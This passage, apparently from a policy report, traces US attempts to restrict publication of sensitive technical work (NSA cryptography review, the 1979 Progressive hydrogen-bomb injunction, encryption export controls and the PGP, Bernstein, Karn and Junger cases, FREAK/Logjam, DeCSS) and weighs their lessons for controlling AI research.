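There is a good case for Inman's scheme, which cost little, needed no courts and threatened nobody with prison. Hellman, once the NSA's best-known opponent, voted for it after Inman privately urged him to, and was later among the first to apply for an NSA research grant. The agency also helped to get a secrecy order lifted from a patent application by Shamir, who thanked it. Davida feared that the scheme would become compulsory, but it did not in its first 16 years. He still maintained in 1989 that the NSA had "bullied the academic community". The National Research Council's finding counts against him, but the Merkle case gives his complaint some support. A count of requested changes leaves out papers that a company quietly drops to please a customer.

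The arrangement also suited an unusually small field. Wallerstein estimated that it had a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. A competent agency could read all of them, at about two a week, and few caused a problem. He warned that other sciences did not share these features.

The government also had some influence through federal grants, which paid for most serious open research in cryptography. In lectures in 1981, an NSA lecturer called the grants a "wedge" that nobody had yet used forcefully, and said this was because many of the officials who awarded them had come from universities and sympathised with academic freedom. The agency had tried in 1980, when it told the National Science Foundation that publishing the likely results of proposals by Adleman and Rivest would harm national security, and offered to discuss funding the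 work itself. The foundation funded both men anyway. Adleman's grant required him to submit potentially classifiable results for review and hold them back for up to 60 days. MIT objected to the same terms for Rivest and negotiated different wording.

Publication did less damage than Inman had feared. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign users had adopted strong encryption much more slowly than he expected: "You had a supply but no demand for it." After thieves took parts of the design of the F-35 fighter jet, he also said that he would approach the question differently if he faced it again, asking how soon the new ciphers could protect companies as well as the government.

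A similar review of AI research would have to cover far more people. Scher estimates that tens of thousands can advance the frontier, whereas the NSA dealt with a few dozen cryptographers, whose papers it could read at a rate of two a week. That difference may be one reason the agency made its 2026 request about code-breaking research to AI companies instead of individual authors.

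## The hydrogen bomb article of 1979

Congress had passed the kind of law for nuclear weapons that the NSA lacked for cryptography. In March 1979 the government used it to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge banned the article, and the ban lasted about six months, until a newspaper printed much the same information from another writer.

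### When US courts may forbid publication

The leading US case on prior restraint concerned the *Saturday Press*, a muckraking Minneapolis newspaper. After it attacked the city's police chief in 1927, the county attorney sued to shut it down, according to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *Near v. Minnesota*. Its editor, Jay Near, took the case to the Supreme Court and won five to four in 1931, as the Minnesota Historical Society's *Near v. Minnesota* recounts. The justices left an exception for wartime, when they thought a government might stop people from obstructing recruitment or from publishing the sailing dates of troop ships or the number and location of soldiers. Near's case involved none of this, so the exception was an aside, and later judges had to work out how far it went.

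In 1971, the Nixon administration tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers. The Supreme Court ruled against it in *New York Times Co. v. United States*, though the justices in the majority gave several different reasons. The best-known test comes from Justice Potter Stewart, who was convinced that the government was right about some of the documents but voted against the ban because he could not say that publishing any of them would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Under this test, a risk of harm is not enough, and harm that arrives years later through other people's work is hard to call immediate.

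Justice William Brennan set a stricter standard. He objected that the government had claimed only that publication "could", "might" or "may" do harm. Even if the danger of a nuclear holocaust could justify censorship in peacetime, he wrote, the government would have to prove that publication would inevitably and directly cause something comparable to endangering a troop ship already at sea. Justice William Douglas noted that numerous sets of the Pentagon Papers already existed and that nobody seemed to control them.

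Justice Byron White, whose vote the newspapers also needed, left the government more scope to block publication. He thought it had failed to justify a ban "at least in the absence of" a suitable law from Congress. Such a law covered the design of a hydrogen bomb, though not the Pentagon Papers.

### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress revised in 1954, created the category of Restricted Data. This category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data the government has removed from the category.

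Most classified information becomes secret when an official decides it should be, but Restricted Data is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment it exists. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, give the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who used only public information to design an atomic bomb on paper in 1976. He wanted to show that plutonium needed better protection. The government classified his design.

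Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, people who disclose such data in order to harm the United States or help a foreign country can go to prison for life. Those who disclose it with only "reason to believe" that someone will use it that way face up to ten years. Both penalties apply even if they obtained the data lawfully. The attorney general can also ask a court for an injunction against anyone who is about to break the law, which gave the government a statutory basis for stopping publication that it had lacked in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971.

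### How the article reached the government

Howard Morland, who wrote the article, was a former Air Force pilot who had come to oppose nuclear weapons. He had little training in physics and no security clearance. According to the Kirkus review of his 1981 book, he worked from encyclopedia articles, college physics books, technical papers, interviews with scientists and officially approved visits to weapons plants. The Energy Department had permitted at least some of the interviews. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021) notes that one of the encyclopedia articles was by Edward Teller, who had worked out the key design concept with the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam in 1951.

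The government later identified three concepts as the essential secret: separate stages, compression and radiation coupling. Roughly, radiation from an atomic bomb in one part of the weapon compresses fuel in another. Morland wanted to show readers a real machine because he thought citizens could not form a sensible opinion about weapons they knew only as an abstraction.

The findings of fact in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) show that the magazine itself sent the article to the government. On 27 February 1979 the Energy Department received a copy from Samuel Day, the managing editor, who asked it to check the technical details. On 1 March the department's general counsel telephoned to say that the article contained Restricted Data and to ask the magazine not to publish it. The next day an assistant secretary met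 the editors and offered to help them rewrite the secret parts. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish unless the government promptly obtained a restraining order. The government sued on 8 March, and Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary restraining order the next day.

The government had a nearly ideal opportunity to act because it knew who the author and the publisher were before the article was printed.

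### Warren's reasons for the ban

At a hearing in Milwaukee on 26 March, the government conceded that some of Morland's information was already public. But it argued that public facts can become secret when someone has "drawn together, synthesized and collated" them, and that the core of the article had never appeared in print. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on nuclear weapons, swore that the public literature did not reveal the design concepts described in the article. The magazine replied that any diligent person could find the information and that other countries either had it or could get it.

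Warren first offered the two sides mediation by a panel of five, including two weapons scientists and two representatives of the media. The idea came from the Federation of American Scientists, which had urged *The Progressive* to consider the damage the article could do and warned that other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, might one day raise the same problem. The magazine's lawyer refused to negotiate over First Amendment rights, according to *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (The Press, New Zealand, 1979). Warren then issued a preliminary injunction forbidding publication until the court could decide the whole case.

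In his opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, because it takes a large, sophisticated industry and a group of resourceful scientists. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country develop the bomb faster by steering it away from some approaches that would fail. In the late 1930s, for example, French physicists working on the chain reaction overlooked the fact that neutrons from one fission could cause further fissions. No nuclear physicist noticed the mistake for about a year, although the idea now seems elementary.

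Warren responded to the argument that other countries would eventually get the bomb by saying that time itself can be critical. He pointed out that Hitler's V-1 and V-2 weapons had come too late to make much difference to the Second World War. He also noted that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb some 26 years after the first American one, and took this as a sign that the information was hard to obtain. This was weak evidence, since his own remarks about industry and scientists offer another explanation.

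Warren treated the case differently from the Pentagon Papers because those documents were historical, the government had shown little danger from them beyond embarrassment, and no specific law had covered them. He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. Most of all, he relied on what he called the "disparity of risk". A mistaken ruling against the magazine would infringe cherished rights but could later be corrected, while a mistaken ruling against the government might help to bring about a nuclear war, which nobody could undo. He therefore compared the article to a report of troop movements in wartime and placed it within the exception in *Near*. He knew of no earlier US case in which a court had restrained a publication in this way.

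This reasoning is hard to reconcile with Stewart's test. Warren found that publication "could materially reduce the time" certain countries would need to obtain a hydrogen bomb. Any harm would depend on a foreign government reading the article, deciding to build the weapon and succeeding, which might take years. Yet Warren also found that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

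The argument relies on the disparity of risk to get from "could" to "would". If the worst outcome is bad enough, even a small chance of it may justify a ban. That is a reasonable way to weigh risks, but it is not Stewart's test, and Brennan had explicitly rejected bans based on conjecture. It would also let a government censor almost any subject for which an expert could describe a terrible enough outcome.

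### The reports at Los Alamos

While the ban was in force, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented the magazine's editors, found a government report, UCRL-5280, in the public section of the library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. In June 1979 both sides agreed that it revealed all three concepts. Officials had declassified it by mistake, along with another report, UCRL-4725. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, said that month in a recording archived by MPR (1979), a Minnesota radio network, that UCRL-5280 had been on the public shelves for at least three years.

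The magazine asked Warren to lift the ban, arguing that the secret was already out. He refused on 15 June. In a ruling also named *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), he held that accidentally declassifying the reports had not, as a matter of law, put them in the public domain. The government had removed them once it discovered the mistake, and he could not tell whether any foreign scientist or agent had read them. He relied partly on an earlier appeals court decision that classified information becomes public only through official disclosure, because readers treat rumours more cautiously than statements from people who know the facts. But a government report on a government library's shelf is at least as authoritative as an official statement.

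The magazine had also submitted recent articles from the *Milwaukee Sentinel* and *Fusion* magazine, but Warren thought they were too speculative to reveal the secret. The *Sentinel* had written that Teller and Ulam "may have come up with some kind of arrangement" that used X-rays to compress the fuel. By then Warren was mainly protecting one concept, radiation coupling, because he had already found in March that the other two might be public. He concluded that only Morland had put all three together accurately and in detail.

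The ruling shows how far a legal definition of "public" can differ from the ordinary one. Warren had to decide whether the government was still entitled to keep the design secret. His answer may have been legally correct, but a foreign physicist who had visited the library in 1977 would still have learned the design.

### The Hansen letter

Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in Mountain View, California, followed the case and set out what he knew about the bomb in an 18-page letter to Senator Charles Percy of Illinois. Copies reached several newspapers. On Saturday 15 September the Justice Department obtained a court order that stopped the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley, from printing the letter. The next day the *Press Connection*, a newspaper in Madison, where *The Progressive* was based, printed it in full, with a diagram and a list of the bomb's main components.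 Neither court order applied to the *Press Connection*. Warren's order covered only the defendants and those who worked or acted for them.

The government dropped its suit on Monday 17 September, six months and eight days after Warren's first order. UPI's *Government drops nuclear secrets suit* (1979) quotes a Justice Department spokesman, Terrence Adamson, as saying that the letter had exposed the three concepts "we were trying to protect". Adamson maintained that this had injured the United States but accepted that the information was now public. The next day the *Chicago Tribune* also printed the whole letter.

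Some officials suspected that the lawsuit had helped to spread the secret. Babcock and O'Toole (1979) reported in *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* that the Energy Department had found "significant language similarities" between Hansen's letter and the government's secret court filings. If the suspicion was correct, Hansen drew on documents that existed only because the government had sued. Either way, the suit showed that the government considered Morland's account worth suppressing, which a foreign weapons designer could not have learned from the article alone.

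The Justice Department considered criminal charges but never brought any. Some of its lawyers thought a prosecution would be flawed because the government had admitted releasing many of the same secrets by mistake. Prosecutors had used the Atomic Energy Act only once before, against a spy.

### What the case settled

*United States v. Progressive* showed that an American judge could be persuaded to forbid publication of a technical idea, even when a private citizen had put it together without access to classified documents. Three appeals judges heard the magazine's case in Chicago on 13 September, but the government withdrew its case four days later, before they had ruled on whether Judge Warren was right. The appeals judges lifted the injunction on 28 September, and the 1 October entry in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) reads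 "dismissed". Warren's opinion does not bind other courts, so Mark and Scher, who cite the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, have little case law to support them.

Knoll thought the government had wanted to avoid a ruling. In *Wrestling with Leviathan*, published in the November 1979 issue of *The Progressive*, he wrote that the magazine had been close to winning and had long suspected that the government would take the first face-saving way out. Knoll had a stake in the case, and the letter gave the government a good reason to drop it. Still, the agencies had withdrawn their secrecy orders on Davida's and Nicolai's inventions the year before, also without a ruling on whether the orders were constitutional.

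The ban worked on the people it named. *The Progressive* did not print the article until November, six months later than planned, and its editors begged an anonymous caller who had a copy not to publish it. When another copy turned up in Australia, beyond the reach of an American injunction, two US officials flew there to investigate. By September, though, the government was trying to contain a different document by another author, and it would have needed a separate court order for each newspaper that received a copy.

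The Energy Department was more cautious in 2015, when the physicist Kenneth Ford published a memoir of his work on the hydrogen bomb. It asked for cuts but did not try to compel them, History News Network reported. The *New York Times* wrote about the dispute, and the book reached first place in several of Amazon's science and technology categories.

### Why the article did not spread hydrogen bombs

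*Does Censorship Make Us Safer?*, a letter on Western Washington University's website, points out that there is no evidence that anyone built a bomb because of *The Progressive*'s article. That lack of evidence shows only so much, since a government that had used the article would have had no reason to say so. India and North Korea have both announced hydrogen bomb tests since 1979, and outsiders can hardly trace where their designers got each idea. But the wave of new hydrogen bombs that the government's witnesses feared did not come.

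The main reason is probably that the design was not the largest obstacle. A hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, and an atomic bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A country must build reactors or enrichment plants before it can put the article to use. The country also needs people who can turn a principle into a working device. According to Wilson, J. Robert Oppenheimer argued soon after the Second World War for controlling nuclear materials more than knowledge.

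That leaves the countries that already had an atomic bomb. Gillette, a reporter who covered the Hansen letter in September 1979, wrote that its details would not help an amateur or a terrorist but would save such a government time. Very few countries were in that position in 1979. The clearest example was India, which had exploded a nuclear device in 1974. The article may have mattered little because hardly anyone could use it.

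Keeping technical details secret can still be useful. The strongest evidence is the physicists' self-censorship in 1940, when German scientists mismeasured graphite and had no American paper to correct them. Quist (2002), in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, adds that Louis Turner of Princeton withheld a paper on making plutonium in a reactor. It might have shown the Germans an easier way to get bomb material than enriching uranium. Germany had capable scientists and a serious programme, so a single measurement could have changed the programme's direction.

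The same history also shows how easily such secrecy can fail. Shortly after Turner held back the plutonium paper, an American journal published a report from Berkeley on the discovery of neptunium, which offered a clue to the same idea. British scientists were so annoyed that their embassy protested. A Soviet physicist also concluded that the United States had made research on the atomic nucleus secret, because American journals had almost stopped printing articles on it.

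Some nuclear secrets were also harder to guess than others. Bethe thought the basic idea of the atomic bomb had involved no real secret, but said of the hydrogen bomb that "this time we have a real secret to protect", according to Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021). Morland's success suggests the secret had become easier to work out by 1979. He had found the principles, though, not a full set of engineering drawings. By Knoll's account, the government eventually said that Morland had got one of the three concepts wrong. It also told the court that some of its own secret filings were more sensitive than the article. The outcome is weak evidence of what would have happened if someone had published those filings.

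### Private inventions that became Restricted Data

Morland had described a weapon that the government had already invented and classified. Officials have very rarely used the Atomic Energy Act to classify something that a private company invented first. According to Secrecy News, they most recently did so in 2001 with SILEX, a method an Australian company had developed for enriching uranium with lasers.

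The Federation of American Scientists at first described SILEX as the only such case, then published a correction. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, the head of the Energy Department's classification office, knew of at least one other, a technology that resembled an older method of separating isotopes by laser. Bryan Siebert, a former head of the same office, remembered that the government had also classified some of the work of KMS Fusion, a private company trying to produce fusion with lasers in the early 1970s. These recollections may be incomplete. Weston-Dawkes said that officials had long approached private researchers whose work might need classifying. In a 1972 notice, the government told anyone working on isotope separation to report a process once they had shown that it worked.

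Under the present rules, "born secret" is less automatic than the phrase suggests. The Department of Energy's *§ 1045.90* allows only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy to classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, and they must do so in writing. The department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but need not reveal any details. Officials must therefore learn of an invention and assess it before the department can classify it.

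In these cases, the government had advantages that it lacked against Hansen. A better enrichment method makes bomb material easier to obtain, so the case for secrecy was stronger than it was for a description of a bomb. The inventors were companies that had laboratories and investors and needed government licences. They probably had little wish to publish, since a company that hopes to sell an enrichment process has good reason to hide the details from its competitors.

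## Export controls on encryption software in the 1990s

Unlike companies with a new enrichment process, many programmers who wrote encryption software wanted to give it away, and no law let the US government classify their work. In the 1990s the government relied on export controls, the power that Joseph Meyer had invoked in his 1977 letter. Americans could write, use and publish strong encryption at home but needed a licence to send it abroad. The internet made this rule hard to enforce, and in January 2000 the government largely stopped applying it to published source code.

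### Encryption on the munitions list

The Arms Export Control Act lets the president decide which items count as "defense articles", and the State Department keeps the resulting US Munitions List. Richey's (1996) court opinion in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* quotes entries that covered tanks, body armour, radar, and software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality", whether or not the software had a military purpose.

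An exporter had to register with the State Department and apply for a licence, and the NSA advised on applications. Anyone unsure whether the list covered a product could file a "commodity jurisdiction request" for a ruling. Congress had barred the courts from reviewing the department's decision to treat an item as a defence article. Wilfully exporting such an item without a licence carried up to ten years in prison.

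US export rules exempted "technical data" that was already public, but this gave programmers little help because the State Department maintained that encryption software was not technical data. An author could therefore print a cipher in a book that foreigners were free to buy, yet still need a licence to send them the same cipher on a disk.

The government also wanted encryption that it could still read. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) describes the Clipper Chip of 1993, a device for which government agencies would have held copies of the keys. Companies and security researchers opposed it, the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the Clinton administration eventually abandoned it. The government continued to pursue the same aim through export rules. From 1997, it let companies export somewhat stronger products if they promised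 to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys.

In December 1996 President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department and took civilian encryption off the munitions list. *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Fletcher, 1999) describes new rules that were still strict. Posting an encryption program on the internet counted as an export unless the author took steps to keep foreigners out. Other software was exempt if it was publicly available, came from fundamental research or was already on sale abroad, but these exemptions did not cover encryption software. Officials had 90 days to decide on a licence application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline, and no court could review the final decision. Printed source code needed no licence, although the government reserved the right to restrict pages that a reader could easily scan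 into a computer.

### PGP

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer and peace activist, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) so that people could encrypt email on their own computers. It used public-key cryptography to exchange keys and a faster conventional cipher to encrypt the message. Zimmermann recalls in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001) that he missed five mortgage payments while writing the software.

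On 5 June 1991 Phil Zimmermann sent his encryption program, PGP, to two friends. One posted it to Peacenet, a network accessible to political activists all over the world. The other put it on bulletin boards around the United States and on Usenet, marked "US only" at Zimmermann's request. He thought the label controlled where Usenet sent the file, but it was only advisory and had little effect.

Volunteers from around the world then offered to improve the program. In September 1992 they and Zimmermann released a second version, with much better cryptography, in about ten languages. US Customs took an interest only after that, more than a year after the first release. It could put pressure on Zimmermann, but by then he had no way to recall the program.

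The criminal investigation lasted three years. On 11 January 1996, the US Attorney in San Jose announced that he would not prosecute anyone over the Usenet posting, and gave no reason. Zimmermann's lawyer suggested several possible reasons in *News Release* (Dubois, 1996). Zimmermann might not have broken the law, or the government might have feared that a court would rule that posting a program on an American site was not an export, or even strike down the export law. Dubois also warned that exporting encryption software was still illegal.

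Intent might also have been hard to prove. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2021) writes that he had wanted PGP to spread all over the world but could not say so during the investigation because it would have helped the prosecutor. He thinks the investigation made the program more popular. He is not a neutral witness, but Bobby Inman had said much the same about the secrecy order on the voice scrambler. Zimmermann also reports that in 2004 Robert Morris, who had retired from the NSA, told him the agency had been particularly worried about PGP's source code because it would show many people how to write their own strong public-key software.

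PGP's supporters later used the exemption for print. In June 1997 Zimmermann's company published the source code of version 5.0 as a set of books, which came to 12 volumes and 6,000 pages according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*. Activists took a set to Norway and scanned it. *Text Formatting in Literary Works* (Antonomasia, 1997), a pseudonymous post to a mailing list, describes how about 80 volunteers then corrected the scanning errors. They had a working program by mid-August.

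Foreigners had already been using PGP for six years when the books appeared. An earlier international version used code that its maker admitted had left the United States illegally. The books provided a copy that had been exported legally, but producing it took two months and a great deal of proofreading. PGPi, the archive for the international versions, had its main site at the University of Oslo and mirrors in at least 14 other countries.

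### Three lawsuits over source code

Three Americans went to court over the controls. None of them obtained a final ruling on whether the rules were constitutional.

| Plaintiff | What he wanted to send abroad or post | Main ruling | How the case ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phil Karn, engineer | A disk of source code from a book the government had cleared for export | District court, 1996: the government may control the disk | Dismissed as moot after the rules changed in 2000 |
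| Daniel Bernstein, mathematician | The source code of his own cipher, with an explanation | Appeals court, 1999: the licensing scheme is an unlawful prior restraint | Opinion withdrawn for a rehearing that never took place; case dismissed in 2003 |
| Peter Junger, law professor | Encryption programs for a course website | Appeals court, 2000: the First Amendment protects source code | Sent back to the lower court without a decision on the rules |

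Karn's case concerned whether source code that could be exported in print could also be exported on disk. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, Bruce Schneier's textbook, which prints the source code of several ciphers. The department agreed within three weeks. In March he asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, and the department classified the disk as a defence article. He appealed twice and received his final refusal in June 1995. The disk's contents had been on a server in Italy since September 1994.

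Richey, the district judge, assumed for the sake of argument that the First Amendment protected the code. He concluded that the government wanted to control the disk because of what it could do, not because of any idea on it. Courts judge such rules by a more lenient test, which requires an important government interest and a restriction no broader than necessary. Karn argued that the restriction achieved nothing because foreigners could already get the code. Richey declined to examine this question because he considered it a foreign policy judgment for the president. He did find one practical difference between the disk and the printed code, since Karn conceded that the printed version took more time and effort to use.

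Bernstein had a stronger claim to be publishing an idea. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he devised a cipher called Snuffle, whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. The export rules restricted encryption software but not hash functions, which are a common tool, and Snuffle used a hash function to encrypt messages. He meant partly to show that the distinction was absurd. The code he submitted to the State Department left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything by itself. The department still told him that he needed a licence for the code, for instructions in English and even for his academic paper. It dropped the requirement for the paper in June 1995, four months after he sued.

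District Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in 1996 that source code was speech and that the State Department's licensing was an unlawful prior restraint. In August 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's rules and ordered the government not to enforce them against Bernstein's work. The courts suspended her order within weeks while the government appealed.

On 6 May 1999 the appeals court upheld the ruling by two votes to one. Judge Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code as mathematicians use equations, to state a method exactly and let others test it. The government argued that code can also run a computer, but she answered that if this were enough to remove protection, people would lose their free speech rights whenever they gave a computer a spoken command it could carry out. The court found the rules unconstitutional because they gave officials almost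 unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for decisions and barred judicial review. The government did not argue that publishing the encryption program Snuffle would cause the direct and immediate harm that might have justified a ban on the hydrogen bomb article.

Fletcher stressed that her ruling was narrow and did not hold that all software is expressive. Her reasoning left room for a licensing law with clear criteria, short deadlines and prompt review by a judge. Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, thought even this ruling went too far. He argued that most people who download encryption code want to use it and could not read it, so exporting it is more like supplying a device than making a statement. That fairly describes how most people used PGP, but it does not fit Bernstein's program, which was incomplete. Nelson accepted that Bernstein might have won a narrower claim about his own work.

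On 30 September 1999, less than five months after the opinion was issued, a majority of the court's active judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and an order by Hug withdrew the opinion (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). The government changed the rules before the rehearing could take place. In April 2000 the appeals court returned the case to Patel, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

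Bernstein challenged the new rules as well. At a hearing in October 2002, a government lawyer assured the court that officials did not want researchers at conferences to email them every time they changed an algorithm. Patel relied on such assurances when she dismissed the case in 2003, without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003) quotes her as saying that he could return to court if he faced "a concrete threat of enforcement".

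Junger wanted to post his programs to show his students how computers work. In July 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of the five programs needed an export licence. It cleared the printed first chapter of his textbook but said an electronic copy might need a licence. He lost in the district court, where the judge considered the code more functional than expressive.

The appeals court reversed that decision on 4 April 2000. Martin (2000) held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. He compared it to a musical score, which musicians can read even though most people cannot. But he wrote that national security can outweigh protected speech, and that judges should consider the code's function when they weigh the two. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rules would reduce it.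 Martin left that question to the lower court, along with whether Junger could challenge the amended rules.

Even people close to these cases have overstated them. In *The Applied Cryptography Case*, Karn (2000) wrote in June that two appeals courts now held source code to be protected speech, although one of the two opinions had been withdrawn almost nine months earlier. Mark and Scher report that the Bernstein court found object code unprotected, but Fletcher expressly gave no opinion on object code because the case did not involve any. *Bernstein* therefore offers less support than they suggest for their view that the First Amendment probably does not cover model weights, which, like object code, machines use directly.

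Only Martin's holding remains, and it binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. It requires the government to justify a restriction on source code, but the government may still succeed.

### Why the rules changed in January 2000

The White House announced looser export rules for encryption on 16 September 1999, and they took effect on 14 January 2000. Authors could post publicly available encryption source code without a licence if they notified the Commerce Department and the NSA when they posted it. Companies could sell mass-market products with keys of any length to most countries after a single government review. Exports to a few embargoed countries remained banned.

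Foreign competition had weakened the argument for the old rules. In June 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University published a survey that found 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 of them used strong ciphers. The count does not show how good the products were or how many people bought them, but it does show that foreign customers who wanted strong encryption had many places to find it.

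American companies complained that they were losing customers because of the export controls. In a brief filed in Bernstein's case, RSA Data Security and others argued that the controls harmed national security by encouraging developers to build good encryption software outside the United States, according to a summary by the digital rights group EFF. The growth of online shopping and banking added to the pressure, since businesses needed customers abroad to trust their websites. By 1999, more than half the members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill that would have relaxed the controls.

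According to a 2003 news report carried by Information Security News, observers credited the three lawsuits with forcing the government to retreat. The lawsuits probably explain the freeing of published source code better than they explain the rest of the reform. All three plaintiffs had fought over such code, and hardly any company's sales depended on exporting it, so the risk of losing in court is a likely reason the government freed it. None of the cases concerned the finished products that companies wanted to sell, and commerce and foreign competition better explain why the government relaxed controls on those.

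The timing also helped the government avoid a binding defeat. It had moved encryption to the Commerce Department shortly before Patel ruled against the State Department's rules, so Bernstein had to challenge the new ones. The same change affected Karn's appeal, and a court sent his case back for further proceedings. In February 1999 a new judge granted him a hearing and the right to demand evidence from the government (Karn, 1999, *Good news in my crypto case*). The January 2000 rules then allowed his disk to be exported before the case was decided. The secrecy orders on Davida's and Nicolai's inventions had ended similarly, without a court decision.

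### Weak keys for foreign customers

The controls affected ordinary commercial software most. From 1992, companies could get quick approval to export mass-market programs if the keys were no longer than 40 bits, so many made two versions. Netscape's web browser, for example, had an American edition that could use 128-bit keys and an international edition that used 40-bit keys.

A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A computer that checks a million keys a second can try them all in 13 days, and several computers can share the work. Each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities, so the same computer would need about 10 trillion trillion years to try every 128-bit key. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke one of Netscape's 40-bit sessions in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley,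 found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. An intelligence agency with purpose-built equipment could presumably do it much faster.

The US government loosened the limits on exported encryption in stages before 2000. From 1997, exported browsers could switch to 128-bit keys when they connected to approved banks. Users could also get full-strength encryption without waiting for the rules to change, by using Fortify, a free tool from an Australian programmer that restored it to the export edition of Netscape. Most people had never heard of Fortify and used the browser as it came. Some Americans also used the weak edition, because they had to declare that they were entitled to the strong one before downloading it.

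Many web servers still supported the export ciphers long after the rules had changed. When a browser opens a secure connection, it and the server first agree on a cipher that both support. Servers kept the export ciphers so that old browsers would still work, and nobody removed them.

In March 2015 a team led by Karthikeyan Bhargavan at Inria, the French computer science institute, disclosed an attack called FREAK on the export-grade encryption that many servers still supported. An attacker who controls part of the network changes the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server replies with a 512-bit RSA key, the longest the old rules allowed, and browsers with a certain bug accept it. The attacker then recovers the two prime numbers behind the key, which by 2015 took less than a day and about $100 of rented computing. More than a third of the websites that browsers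 trusted were vulnerable, including the NSA's.

Logjam, which researchers disclosed two months later, did the same to the Diffie-Hellman method. Real systems use a very large prime where Ann and Ben used 17, and export rules had limited that prime to 512 bits. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same prime, so after a week of calculations on that one number, an attacker could break individual connections to them in about a minute each. About 8 percent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. American servers and browsers were at risk along with everyone else's, 15 years after the government had stopped requiring weak encryption.

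### Failure or costly delay

The controls did not keep strong encryption away from foreigners who wanted it. PGP was on networks that reached other countries from the day of its release. The contents of Karn's disk were on an Italian server before the State Department had answered his first appeal. The people the NSA most wanted to overhear, such as foreign governments and terrorists, also had the best reasons to look for something better than a browser with 40-bit encryption. Because of the controls, American companies lost sales and users everywhere had worse security than they could have had.

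The controls look more successful if the aim was to delay strong encryption in mass-market products. Most people use whatever encryption their browser or email program provides. A handful of American companies made the most popular programs, and they complied because they had offices, revenue and other licences to protect. Foreign users of exported browsers mostly had weak encryption for about five years, from the start of online commerce in the mid-1990s until 2000. Only the agencies know how much intelligence they gained in that time, so outsiders cannot say whether it justified the controls.

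The controls do not explain all of the delay. Encryption spread slowly even after the government lifted them. Around half of all web pages still loaded without it in 2016, and most people have never encrypted an email with PGP or anything else. Inman's explanation, that encryption was available but few people wanted it, fits these later years better than export policy does. The controls probably explain why the encryption that foreigners used in the 1990s was weak, but only a small part of why encryption went unused elsewhere.

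On either reading, export controls offer little help to a government that wants to contain a published AI method. They delayed products whose makers the government could identify, but the ciphers themselves were in textbooks the whole time. Similarly, a company that built a published training method into a commercial model might obey an export rule, but a foreign laboratory could work from the paper. The laboratory would still need chips, an important difference from PGP, which anyone with a home computer could run. Slow review would also be a problem. The State Department spent 15 months on Karn's floppy disk, nearly twice as long as AI developers have typically needed to halve the compute for a given level of performance.

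## Court orders against the DVD decryption program

A court can act much faster than the State Department did over Phil Karn's floppy disk. Film studios got a court order against DeCSS, a short program that unlocks DVDs, 15 weeks after it first appeared, but hundreds of websites had already posted it. Companies brought the American cases, although the US government joined one to defend the law. The cases are still the closest test of what a judge can do about short code that strangers have already copied.

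### How DeCSS worked and spread

Studios began selling films on DVD in 1997, after the film, electronics and computer industries had agreed on an encryption method called the Content Scramble System (CSS). A player needs the CSS algorithm and a secret key to show a film. Manufacturers got both under licence and had to keep them confidential. The industries later put the DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA) in charge of licensing. In 1999 Linux, a free operating system, had no licensed player, so its users could not watch their DVDs on their computers.

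In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online took apart a licensed software player and extracted what they needed to decrypt CSS. Their program saved a film to the hard drive as an ordinary file, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* (Second Circuit, 2001). The copy looked almost identical to the original, and free software could compress it enough to send over the internet.

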